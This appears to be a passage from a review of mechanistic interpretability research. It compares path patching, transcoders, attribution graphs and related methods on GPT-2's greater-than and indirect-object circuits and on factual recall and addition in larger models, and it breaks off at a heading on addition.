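Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built the task from the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They used 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "siege" or "voyage", and start years YY from 02 to 98. They excluded years like 1700 because each is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the model would never naturally produce "00" after "17".

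The main metric is the probability difference, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year $y$:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

The metric runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. The model's most probable continuation was always a valid year. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because of how long wars and voyages last in the training text. The metric doesn't capture this drop because it counts all later years equally.

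The corrupted prompts replace the start year's last two digits with "01". A component that normally raises the probability of years after 41 will then raise the probability of years after 01, including many wrong answers, so the probability difference falls.

### How the start year reaches the late layers

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route from each of these 156 components to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 1 in layer 9 (head 9.1) mattered most. Attention heads have to bring the start year to these MLPs at the final position. Patching the routes into the MLPs showed that head 9.1 feeds MLP 9 and that six heads in layers 5 to 8 feed MLP 8. At the final position, these heads attend to the start year and write a signal indicating that year.

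MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above the start year, and MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through later MLPs. Corrupting its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct route mattered more. Corrupting it reduced performance by 56%, compared with 16% for the indirect route.

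The team tested the whole circuit by feeding the corrupted prompt to every path outside it. The probability difference was 0.727, about 90% of the full model's. When only the circuit received the corrupted prompt, the difference fell to −0.366, so GPT-2 gave more probability to years that were too early.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, identified the same part of the model without using a corrupted prompt. They trained per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and traced the strongest paths backwards through the features with attention patterns fixed, much as in later attribution graphs. On one prompt, the strongest paths ran through features in MLP 10, which received input from earlier features through head 9.1.

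They then checked the link in a way that does not depend on any prompt. The strength with which feature $i$ in layer 0 drives feature $j$ in layer 10 through head 9.1 is

$$\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(0,i)}\right)^{\top} \left(W_{OV}^{(9,1)}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(10,j)}$$

where $f_{\text{dec}}$ and $f_{\text{enc}}$ are the directions that a feature writes and reads, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. All three are fixed weights. The layer-0 features with the strongest links responded most to two-digit numbers, although two-digit numbers make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. It would be hard to get that result by chance, and it supports the path-patching finding that head 9.1 carries the year.

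The two studies agree less on where head 9.1 sends its output. In the path-patching circuit, MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9, and head 9.1 influences it through MLP 9. In the transcoder paths, features in MLP 10 read directly from head 9.1. Both routes could exist, but neither study measured how much of the behaviour depends on each.

The interpretability company Goodfire published the 2025 study, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" has a dense band of features running from the token "11" to the final position, most concentrated in the later layers. The results of all three studies therefore agree on which token matters and roughly where in the network the model uses it.

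Both transcoder methods hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out an effect that patching picked up. The heads attend to the start year more strongly for some years than for others, and only weakly when the year is 01. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted only the signals that determine where the heads attend, performance fell by 15%.

### How the late layers compare two years

The studies differ most over what happens inside the MLP layers. All of them used nearly the same calculation to describe a unit, whether the unit is a neuron or a transcoder feature. Let $a_u(YY)$ be the activation of unit $u$ when the start year is $YY$, and let $w_u(ZZ)$ be what the unit adds to the logit of year $ZZ$ per unit of activation. Its contribution is

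$$H_u(YY, ZZ) = a_u(YY)\, w_u(ZZ)$$

In a heatmap of one neuron's direct contribution to the logits, with start years as rows and predicted years as columns, every row is the same pattern multiplied by a different number. Greater-than needs a different pattern in each row, because the boundary has to be at 11 for a war that began in 1711 and at 60 for one that began in 1760. Hanna and colleagues therefore concluded that no single neuron can compute greater-than. The same is true of a single transcoder feature, which also writes a fixed pattern scaled by its activation.

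So the model has to add up many units. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and when Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each one, most had almost no effect. The ten most important neurons together gave an imperfect version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one. Individually they look untidy:

- The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50.
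- The fourth always raises later years, whatever the start year.
- The tenth lowers all years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century.

Transcoder features describe the same layer with fewer units. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked the features and neurons of MLP 10 by how much their activations varied across prompts. They then kept the top $k$ features or neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability difference. Features did better than neurons with fewer than 24 units. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. The three most variable features each fire for a range of start years and raise the probability of the years that follow.

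This is the only direct numerical comparison between the model's own units and learned features on this task, but the features never recovered the original model's full performance. The team also ranked neurons by variance, whereas Hanna and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the answer. A neuron can vary a lot between prompts and still write little to the year logits, so the comparison may exaggerate how many neurons the layer needs.

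Performance also dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the feature hurts performance because it boosts all the years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because their version of the metric converts only the year logits into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every year's logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. The drop must come from unevenness in the boost, or from the feature's effect on layer 11 and the final normalisation.

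### The features in Goodfire's graph

Goodfire trained its CLT on 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer (589,824 in total), of which about 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire describes as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues.

The team built a graph for the 1711 prompt alone. For each of the ten most probable output tokens, they took the 16 features with the largest edges to that token, giving 160 features before removing duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years through the local replacement model and drew the same kind of heatmap as in the 2023 study. For each feature, they summed everything it writes from its own layer onwards. The team picked the features below by hand because they were clear or interesting.

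| Feature | Start years for which it contributes | Predicted years it raises | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, and especially above 60 | Later years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | Little dependence on the start year | Above about 15 | The largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages |
| 461858 | Only 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30; it lowers later ones | Tokens before larger numbers, within the same range |
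| 349410 | Only 11 | Around 11 | Tokens before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range; it lowers larger ones | Tokens before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years; it lowers odd ones | The "and" in "pros and cons" |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 | Tokens before a 2 |

The first two features resemble the neuron that always raises later years. Feature 425104 has the largest edge to the answer "18", and it raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire found this puzzling because, in ordinary text, the feature fires just before the later dates in a passage, as if it were comparing them. The team says the reason for the mismatch is unclear and may come from looking at each feature in isolation. The product formula explains much of the mismatch. The text examples show when the feature fires, and the heatmap's columns show what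 it writes, which is the same pattern every time. A feature that computed greater-than on its own would not fit that formula.

The layers don't quite match the earlier work either. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8. If the numbering runs through the layers in order, all the features in the table are in layers 7 to 9, while the neurons in the 2023 study are in MLP 10. A CLT feature can write directly to every later layer, so one feature in layer 8 may represent computation that the path-patching circuit spreads over MLPs 8, 9 and 10. CLTs are prone to such shortcuts, so the graph is weak evidence against the finding that MLP 8 acts mostly through later MLPs.

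### Why the features are narrower than the neurons

Goodfire concluded that its features give a "somewhat less clean" picture than the neurons. Some features work only for a few start years, so they look like entries in a lookup table, and others have no obvious connection to the task. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how training rewards sparse transcoders.

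A small invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose there are only ten years, 1 to 10, and the network has to lower the score of every year up to and including the start year. In a broad design, unit $k$ switches on when the start year is $k$ or later, and it lowers the score of year $k$ alone. In a narrow design, unit $k$ switches on only when the start year is $k$, and it lowers the scores of all years from 1 to $k$. Both designs have ten units and give the same output for every start year, but for start year 7 the broad design has seven active units and the narrow design has one. Transcoder training penalises active features, so it will favour the narrow design even if the model uses the broad one.

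Narrow features are therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 uses a lookup table, though they don't rule it out. Hanna and colleagues raised the possibility that the MLPs had memorised which years come after each start year. They also found that the signals entering the MLPs lie along a curve in order of start year, which would suit a more general number mechanism. But removing the dimensions that contain the curve barely changed performance, and erasing all the year information that a linear method can read from the heads' output only lowered the probability difference from 0.817 to 0.647. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure into separate features, but nobody has shown that GPT-2 relies on the structure in this task.

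The choice of prompts also affects how features rank, as Goodfire acknowledges. Suppose a narrow feature adds 1 to the right logit, but only when the start year is 11, and a broad feature adds 0.2 for every start year. On the 1711 prompt, the narrow feature's contribution is five times larger. Averaged over 100 start years, the narrow feature contributes 0.01 and the broad feature still contributes 0.2. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features by variance instead. A feature that is either on or off varies most if it is on for half of the prompts, so their method favours features that cover a wide range of years over those that are almost always on or off. Consistent with this bias, their top features fire on ranges of years.

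However, selection can't fully explain the narrow features. Goodfire measured how widely each feature responds on about 100 prompts, so feature 349410 would respond only to 11 no matter how the team had found it. The single prompt explains why narrow features rank so high in the graph, but sparsity is the more likely reason they exist. None of the three studies tested this by training transcoders of different sparsity on GPT-2 and comparing the widths of their greater-than features.

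A single attribution graph covers less than the 2023 path-patching circuit. Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces", which record one run of a program without giving the general algorithm. The 2023 circuit covers all the start years, and it also recovered 98.8% of performance on a different sentence, "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17". GPT-2 even uses the circuit on sentences where it gives the wrong answer, such as "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", for which the model still predicts a later year. To find this reuse with attribution graphs, a researcher would have to compare graphs from many prompts.

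### The parity feature

In the Goodfire study, feature 399423 promotes even years after an odd start year and ranks sixth out of 146 features for the answer "20". Lindsey and colleagues call it a seemingly inappropriate heuristic for the task, and nothing like it appears in the 2023 circuit.

The 2023 method would probably have missed parity features even if GPT-2 relied on them. After 1711 there are 88 valid two-digit years, 44 even and 44 odd. A unit that raises the probability of even years mostly moves probability from one valid year to another, so the probability difference hardly changes. The corrupted prompt also hides parity, because 01 and 11 are both odd and a unit that fires on odd start years stays on in both runs. The attribution graph has neither problem. It scores features by their effect on one answer at a time, so a feature that raises all even years gets a high score for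 "20", even though it doesn't separate valid years from invalid ones.

The parity feature may therefore help GPT-2 choose among the valid years, a choice that the probability difference doesn't measure. If so, the two methods don't contradict each other here. The feature that favours multiples of 5, which Goodfire also found, fits this reading, since people often give dates as round numbers.

The team also describes feature 399423 as an abstract detector of opposites, because it fires on phrases like "right or wrong". That interpretation rests only on the text examples and the heatmap. Goodfire did not ablate or steer any of its features, whereas the 2023 study based its claims about heads and MLP layers on interventions on GPT-2 itself. One simple check is to suppress feature 399423 in the original model and see whether probability shifts from even years to odd ones.

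## Indirect object identification, a circuit made of attention heads

Much of the greater-than circuit's computation happens in MLP layers, which transcoders replace. By contrast, the published GPT-2 Small circuit for indirect object identification, the John and Mary task, consists entirely of attention heads. Half of them influence the answer by changing where other heads attend. Researchers have run patching methods and several newer decompositions on this task in this model, so those methods can be compared directly. The evidence about attribution graphs is indirect and comes from how the method works and from its results on other prompts.

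### The task and the 26 heads

Given "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and four colleagues used path patching and knockouts of whole groups of heads to identify the heads responsible. They kept 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven groups.

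Each head in these groups forms a query at the position it writes to and a key at every position it could read from. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that position. The value is the information the head copies from there.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Write each token's identity to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
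| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to a name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Affect the output directly when the name movers are knocked out |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the right name |

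Wang and colleagues also identified which attention input each connection feeds. The previous-token heads feed the keys of the induction heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads, which feed the queries of the name movers. Together, these connections detect that "John" is repeated and steer the name movers away from it, which leaves "Mary" to be copied.

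Patching one head at a time would have missed most of the backup heads. The team found them by knocking out all three name movers together and keeping every head whose direct effect on the logit difference then exceeded 2%. This kind of search requires guessing in advance which heads belong together, and it is no longer standard practice.

### How the corrupted prompt reorders the heads

Even exact patching does not give one stable ranking of these heads. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored all 144 heads in both patching directions on 1,000 prompt pairs. Let $N$ be the drop in the logit difference when a head gets its corrupted output in the clean run, and $D$ the rise when it gets its clean output back in the corrupted run. The paper calls the gap between them the interaction:

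$$I = N - D$$

A head has an interaction of 0 if it contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing. In the OR gate described earlier, $N$ is 0 and $D$ is 1 for each signal, so the interaction is −1.

The corrupted prompts in this experiment contain three different names, as in "Mary and John went to the shop; Paul gave a drink to", so no name repeats. Researchers call them ABC prompts. On these, the two directions rank the heads very differently:

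| Heads | Rank by $N$ (corrupting in the clean run) | Rank by $D$ (restoring in the corrupted run) |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 12 | 1 |
| The four backups that behave like name movers | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

Head 9.9 has a $D$ of 2.575, the largest of any head, but an $N$ of only 0.294. Restoring it recovers much of the answer, while corrupting it does little damage because the rest of the clean run makes up for most of the loss. The nine early heads show the reverse pattern. Their signal is useful only if the later heads that depend on it are working normally, so restoring one early head alone does almost nothing.

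Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction. When the logit difference varies smoothly with the residual stream,

$$I = \delta_{\text{head}}^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the logit difference. If the prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature is 0. In either case the patching direction hardly matters.

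When the corrupted prompt only swaps the name tokens, the two patching directions rank GPT-2 Small's heads very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With ABC prompts the correlation is 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it is 0.15. On the greater-than task, whose corrupted prompts start in year 01, the correlation in GPT-2 Small is 0.513, so patching in the other direction would probably change the ranking of many heads there too.

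Swapped names can also mislead. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition probably behaves similarly in both, and patching it changes little. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. A researcher who used only swapped names and kept the highest-scoring heads would conclude that induction plays no part in the task.

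Scores for single heads also fail to predict what happens when several heads change together. After corrupting all three name movers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the other heads again. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect as before. Other backups did step in:

- Head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31.
- Head 11.2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).
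- Heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07.

The largest reported change was in head 10.7, a negative name mover, which went from −1.25 to +0.27. That is a shift of 1.52, compared with about 1.03 for the four listed backups combined. So a good part of the model's resistance to losing its name movers comes from a head that stops reducing support for the right answer, rather than from backups taking over. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in their knockouts, while the 2026 experiment used activations from ABC prompts, which may account for some differences between the results.

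The 26 heads also do not account for all of attention's contribution. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 once it is corrupted. A faithfulness score ablates the outside heads with the circuit intact, so it measures only the first of these effects.

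### How many of the heads EAP and EAP-IG recover

Despite these problems, the 26 heads are the usual standard for judging faster methods. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads with several methods and compared the rankings with this set. EAP-IG's top ten heads were all among the 26.

The paper scores the whole ranking by average precision. At each correct head in the list, one calculates the share of heads up to that point that are correct, and the score is the average of these shares. It is 1 if all 26 correct heads come first. The EAP family, which includes plain EAP, EAP-IG and a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence, scored between 0.86 and 0.89. EAP and EAP-IG therefore reproduce most of Wang and colleagues' list without knocking out groups of heads.

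Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, spectral circuit analysis, which doesn't use corrupted prompts. It takes gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, extracts the few directions that the gradients share, and scores each head by how much it contributes to them. Its top ten heads were also all correct, but its average precision was only 0.694. Most of the gap with the EAP methods arises between ranks 15 and 50, where they find the induction and duplicate-token heads and the spectral method does not.

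This is what one would expect from the interaction results. The early heads show up mainly by contrast with a prompt in which no name repeats, and the spectral method doesn't use such a prompt. It does better on the name movers, ranking them at an average position of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. Scores based on corrupting the clean run tend to understate the importance of those heads. The EAP methods also used the same type of ABC corruption as Wang and colleagues, so their high scores are weak evidence of how well they would do with swapped names.

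### Why an attribution graph leaves these heads out

In a standard attribution graph, attention heads are part of the edges rather than nodes, because each edge sums every linear path between two nodes, through all the heads that connect their positions. The graph for the shop prompt would probably have strong edges from the token "Mary" to the output "Mary", which would include the name movers' contributions without identifying those heads. A researcher can split an edge by head, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for head 9.1 in the greater-than task, and this should identify the name movers, because they copy a value.

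An attribution graph would not identify the S-inhibition heads in the same way. They act on the name movers' queries, so, like component Q in the earlier example, they have an effect under patching but no edge through the frozen attention pattern. The graph would show a strong edge from "Mary" and a weak one from "John", but not the route that made them unequal.

The same applies to every head that feeds the S-inhibition heads. According to Wang and colleagues, 13 of the 26 heads (the S-inhibition heads and the nine before them) act through this route. Some of their signal could still reach the output through MLP features, so their influence in a real graph might not be exactly zero. But the main explanation for "Mary" would be that the prompt contains "Mary", and the prompt also contains "John".

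Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They concentrated on prompts where attention was not central to the computation, and they report many others for which fixed attention patterns made the graphs "essentially useless". Even their graph for the acronym "DAG" probably has a gap, because the word "National" has almost no influence in it and they suspect that the word acts mainly through attention patterns. The published graphs therefore come disproportionately from tasks where the limitation does little harm, which matters for any comparison with patching.

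### Adding attention to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues also outlined a way to fix it. Before normalisation across positions, a head's attention score from position $q$ to position $s$ is the product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score splits into pairs:

$$S_{q,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (f_i W_Q)(g_j W_K)^{\top}$$

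$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d$ is the size of the query. The formula leaves out normalisation and transcoder errors. Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the reading position and one at a position the head might read, raises or lowers attention. For a name mover on the shop prompt, the pair "John is a repeat" at the final position and "John" at the earlier one should have a large negative term, which is the S-inhibition effect that the standard graph lacks.

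The drawback is that a single head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it connects, given about a hundred active features at each position. Several heads may also share one computation, in which case examining the pairs for only one head could be misleading.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already combined transcoders with sparse autoencoder features and traced what heads copy, which gives a strictly linear graph for a given input. It also gives an example of how a single feature helps form a crucial attention pattern. Four months after the original circuit-tracing paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

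OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Its sparse attention units, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), do for attention layers roughly what transcoder features do for MLPs, and the group calls the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, could generate attribution graphs of this kind for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

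Lorsa units are separate nodes in these graphs. For each one, the site lists the features that contribute most to where it attends, both individually and in query-key pairs. On the shop prompt, an S-inhibition signal should appear in that list. However, the published example uses a different kind of prompt, about Dallas and Austin, and a model other than GPT-2 Small. A direct check against the 26 heads would also require matching Lorsa units to the model's own heads, and one unit may not correspond to one head.

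### What other decompositions recover

Researchers have several ways to look inside GPT-2's heads without attribution graphs. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of the circuit by breaking down the signals that pass between heads. It identifies features that the heads use to communicate, along with redundant paths that earlier studies had not described. Researchers had thought that the circuit tracked the positions of the names, but features from sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs suggest that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". Both results add to the head-level account of the circuit by describing what the heads pass to one another, which patching whole heads cannot reveal.

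Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat each head and MLP layer as a lookup that selects from a set of values. A head's selection is its attention pattern. Their method, UNPACK, needs no patching or training. It holds the selections at their recorded values, as an attribution graph does, but it also passes credit back to the components that produced the selections, which an attribution graph does not. At every head, UNPACK splits the credit equally between the key, query and value routes. This equal split is a convention, so the amount of credit on a route does not measure the route's effect, but UNPACK still shows the route.

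The team checked the result against the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. They ran 100 prompts, started from the heads at the receiving end of each connection, and ranked the earlier heads by credit:

| Connection | Median rank of the expected heads | How often they appear |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers, by the query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, by the value | 1 | 95% |
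| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads, by the value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads, by the key | 3 | 98% |

The first result holds only for the query. For the key, the S-inhibition heads have a median rank of 10 and appear only 48% of the time. UNPACK also recovers the suppression of "John" at the token level. On ABC prompts, the third name receives 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting itself. On the real task, the second "John" receives only 7.3% of the credit for predicting "John", slightly below the 8.7% that a name in that position gets for predicting an unrelated name.

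This is strong agreement between a method that only observes and one that intervenes, but Chen and colleagues chose their starting points from the known circuit, so they confirmed its connections rather than discovering them. They also left layer 0 out of these rankings, which excludes two of the three duplicate-token heads. Including layer 0 makes some ranks worse.

Layer-0 components receive high credit on every prompt, like a constant bias. To separate them from the heads that matter for the task, the team had to compare the task with ABC prompts. On ABC prompts, components from the published connections in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in layer 0 barely changed. So although the method builds its graph without a contrast pair, the team still needed one to tell which parts of the graph belong to the task.

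The other 2026 method, from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), breaks each weight matrix into components of the form $u v^{\top}$, which read one direction, $v$, and write another, $u$. Each component switches on together with a sparse feature of the residual stream, so it has a set of texts that help to interpret it. A transcoder is a special case of this method. The team trained the decomposition on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small, including those inside the attention heads, for a total of 442,368 components.

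On this task they found components that match the known roles of several heads:

- In induction head 5.5, one query component is active on names and one key component on tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppresses the head's induction pattern.
- Output components of duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to the value components of S-inhibition head 8.6.
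- Output components of head 8.6 feed query components of the name movers and the negative name movers.

Cao and colleagues tested the S-inhibition step by deleting one query-key pair from the weights of head 8.6. The head's attention at the S-inhibition position fell substantially. This is better evidence than a ranking because the test changes the original model rather than a substitute. It establishes what controls the head's attention, but we can't determine how much the final answer depends on that pair from the change in attention alone.

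The training used no information about the circuit, but the analysis focused on heads whose roles Wang and colleagues had already described. Some components are also less specific than the mechanism. Induction on the shop prompt requires something like "the token after John", but the component in head 5.5 represents "a token after a name". The roles of several similar components remain unclear.

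## Two-step factual recall and addition

Patching produced the John and Mary circuit, and newer methods then had to match it. For two-step factual recall, the attribution graph came first, and later studies looked for the same steps in other models and other units and mostly found them. For addition, attribution graphs show a table of memorised digit pairs, while other methods show trigonometry, and the two accounts look incompatible.

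### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model that had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" might skip the middle step.

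The team found evidence of both a two-step path and a shortcut that runs alongside it. In the two-step path, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas features and this group together lead to features that promote "Austin".

To check the graph, the team steered groups of features in Haiku itself to negative multiples of their value:

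- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku answered with other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but barely affected Texas.
- Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals.

They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku output "Sacramento". A model that relied only on the shortcut would still have output "Austin", so this is good evidence that the Texas step can control the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through the Texas step, because the experiment pushed features well outside their normal values. If the two routes work like the OR gate described earlier, removing the Texas features alone might change little.

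The Dallas prompt is also an example selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, shows the same mixture. Lindsey and colleagues describe its graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in the review by researchers from five organisations. Texas features become active before the features that promote "Austin", and other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin.

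Hanna and colleagues used their circuit-tracer library to repeat the California swap in Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their value on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%. The remaining 8.7% could come from the shortcut, or from Texas features left out of the group.

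Researchers could also use patching to look for the Texas step, but they would need to choose prompts that distinguish the city from the state, a distinction that feature labels provide in an attribution graph. If patching activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt changes the answer to "Sacramento", the patched activations might carry either the city or the state, because both differ between the prompts. Adding a prompt about Houston would help separate them. An activation that carries only "Texas" should be the same for Dallas and Houston, while one that carries the city should differ.

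### The same steps in Llama's neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for this path in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a transcoder. The team wrote 50 questions in the style of "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and used RelP to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared at many token positions in the circuits for every dataset, and so gave little information about any particular task.

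On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written based on the texts that activate each neuron. These fell into six groups that match the categories from the Haiku study, with six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin". The team then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

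This result is encouraging and suggests that different models solve the question in a similar way. It isn't a strict replication, because both the model and the units differ from those in the Haiku study, so it can't confirm that the Haiku graph is accurate. Both RelP and circuit tracing also leave out effects on attention patterns.

The two-step account also rests on 23 neurons that a person chose from 257 high-scoring ones after the Haiku study had published its categories, and it leaves out the other 234. Some of the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The two-step account depends on distinguishing the city from the state, and a neuron that fires for many Texan places could plausibly belong to either group.

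The most systematic result concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group. Its automatically generated description is the word "is" in text about state capitals. Scaling its activation to between 0 and 2 times the original value could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the 50 questions.

The paper treats this as evidence that the model maps states to their capitals internally. The flip does show that the state is available as a candidate answer, but a model that derived "Texas" and "Austin" each directly from "Dallas" would behave the same way. Steering the Texas group is more direct evidence for the two-step path because it changed which capital the model named, but the paper reports that test only for the Dallas question.

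### Addition with lookup-table features

Lindsey and colleagues also built a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. The graph has two parallel paths. One is approximate and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup-table" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

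To interpret the features, the team recorded each one's activation at the "=" sign on 10,000 problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid with one number on each axis, a feature for sums ending in 5 appears as diagonal stripes, and a lookup feature for 6 and 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots.

The lookup feature is active well beyond arithmetic prompts. It fires in citations of the journal *Polymer*, for instance. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Haiku therefore seems to use the feature as a general tool for adding last digits.

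*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds part of this picture in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again over all 10,000 problems. For each last digit of the sum, the team looked for neurons whose attribution scores separate the problems with that last digit from the rest. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random problem with that last digit scores higher than a random problem without it, where 0.5 is chance. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and the paper suggests that they may track the approximate size of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same kinds of neurons, and the new paper adds evidence that they contribute to the output.

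These neurons correspond to Haiku's "sum ends in 5" feature, not to its lookup feature for 6 and 9. The search would probably have missed a neuron that matched the lookup feature. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and a neuron that fires only for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 covers two of them. Its AUROC would be about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the paper lists only neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2.

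### Addition on a helix

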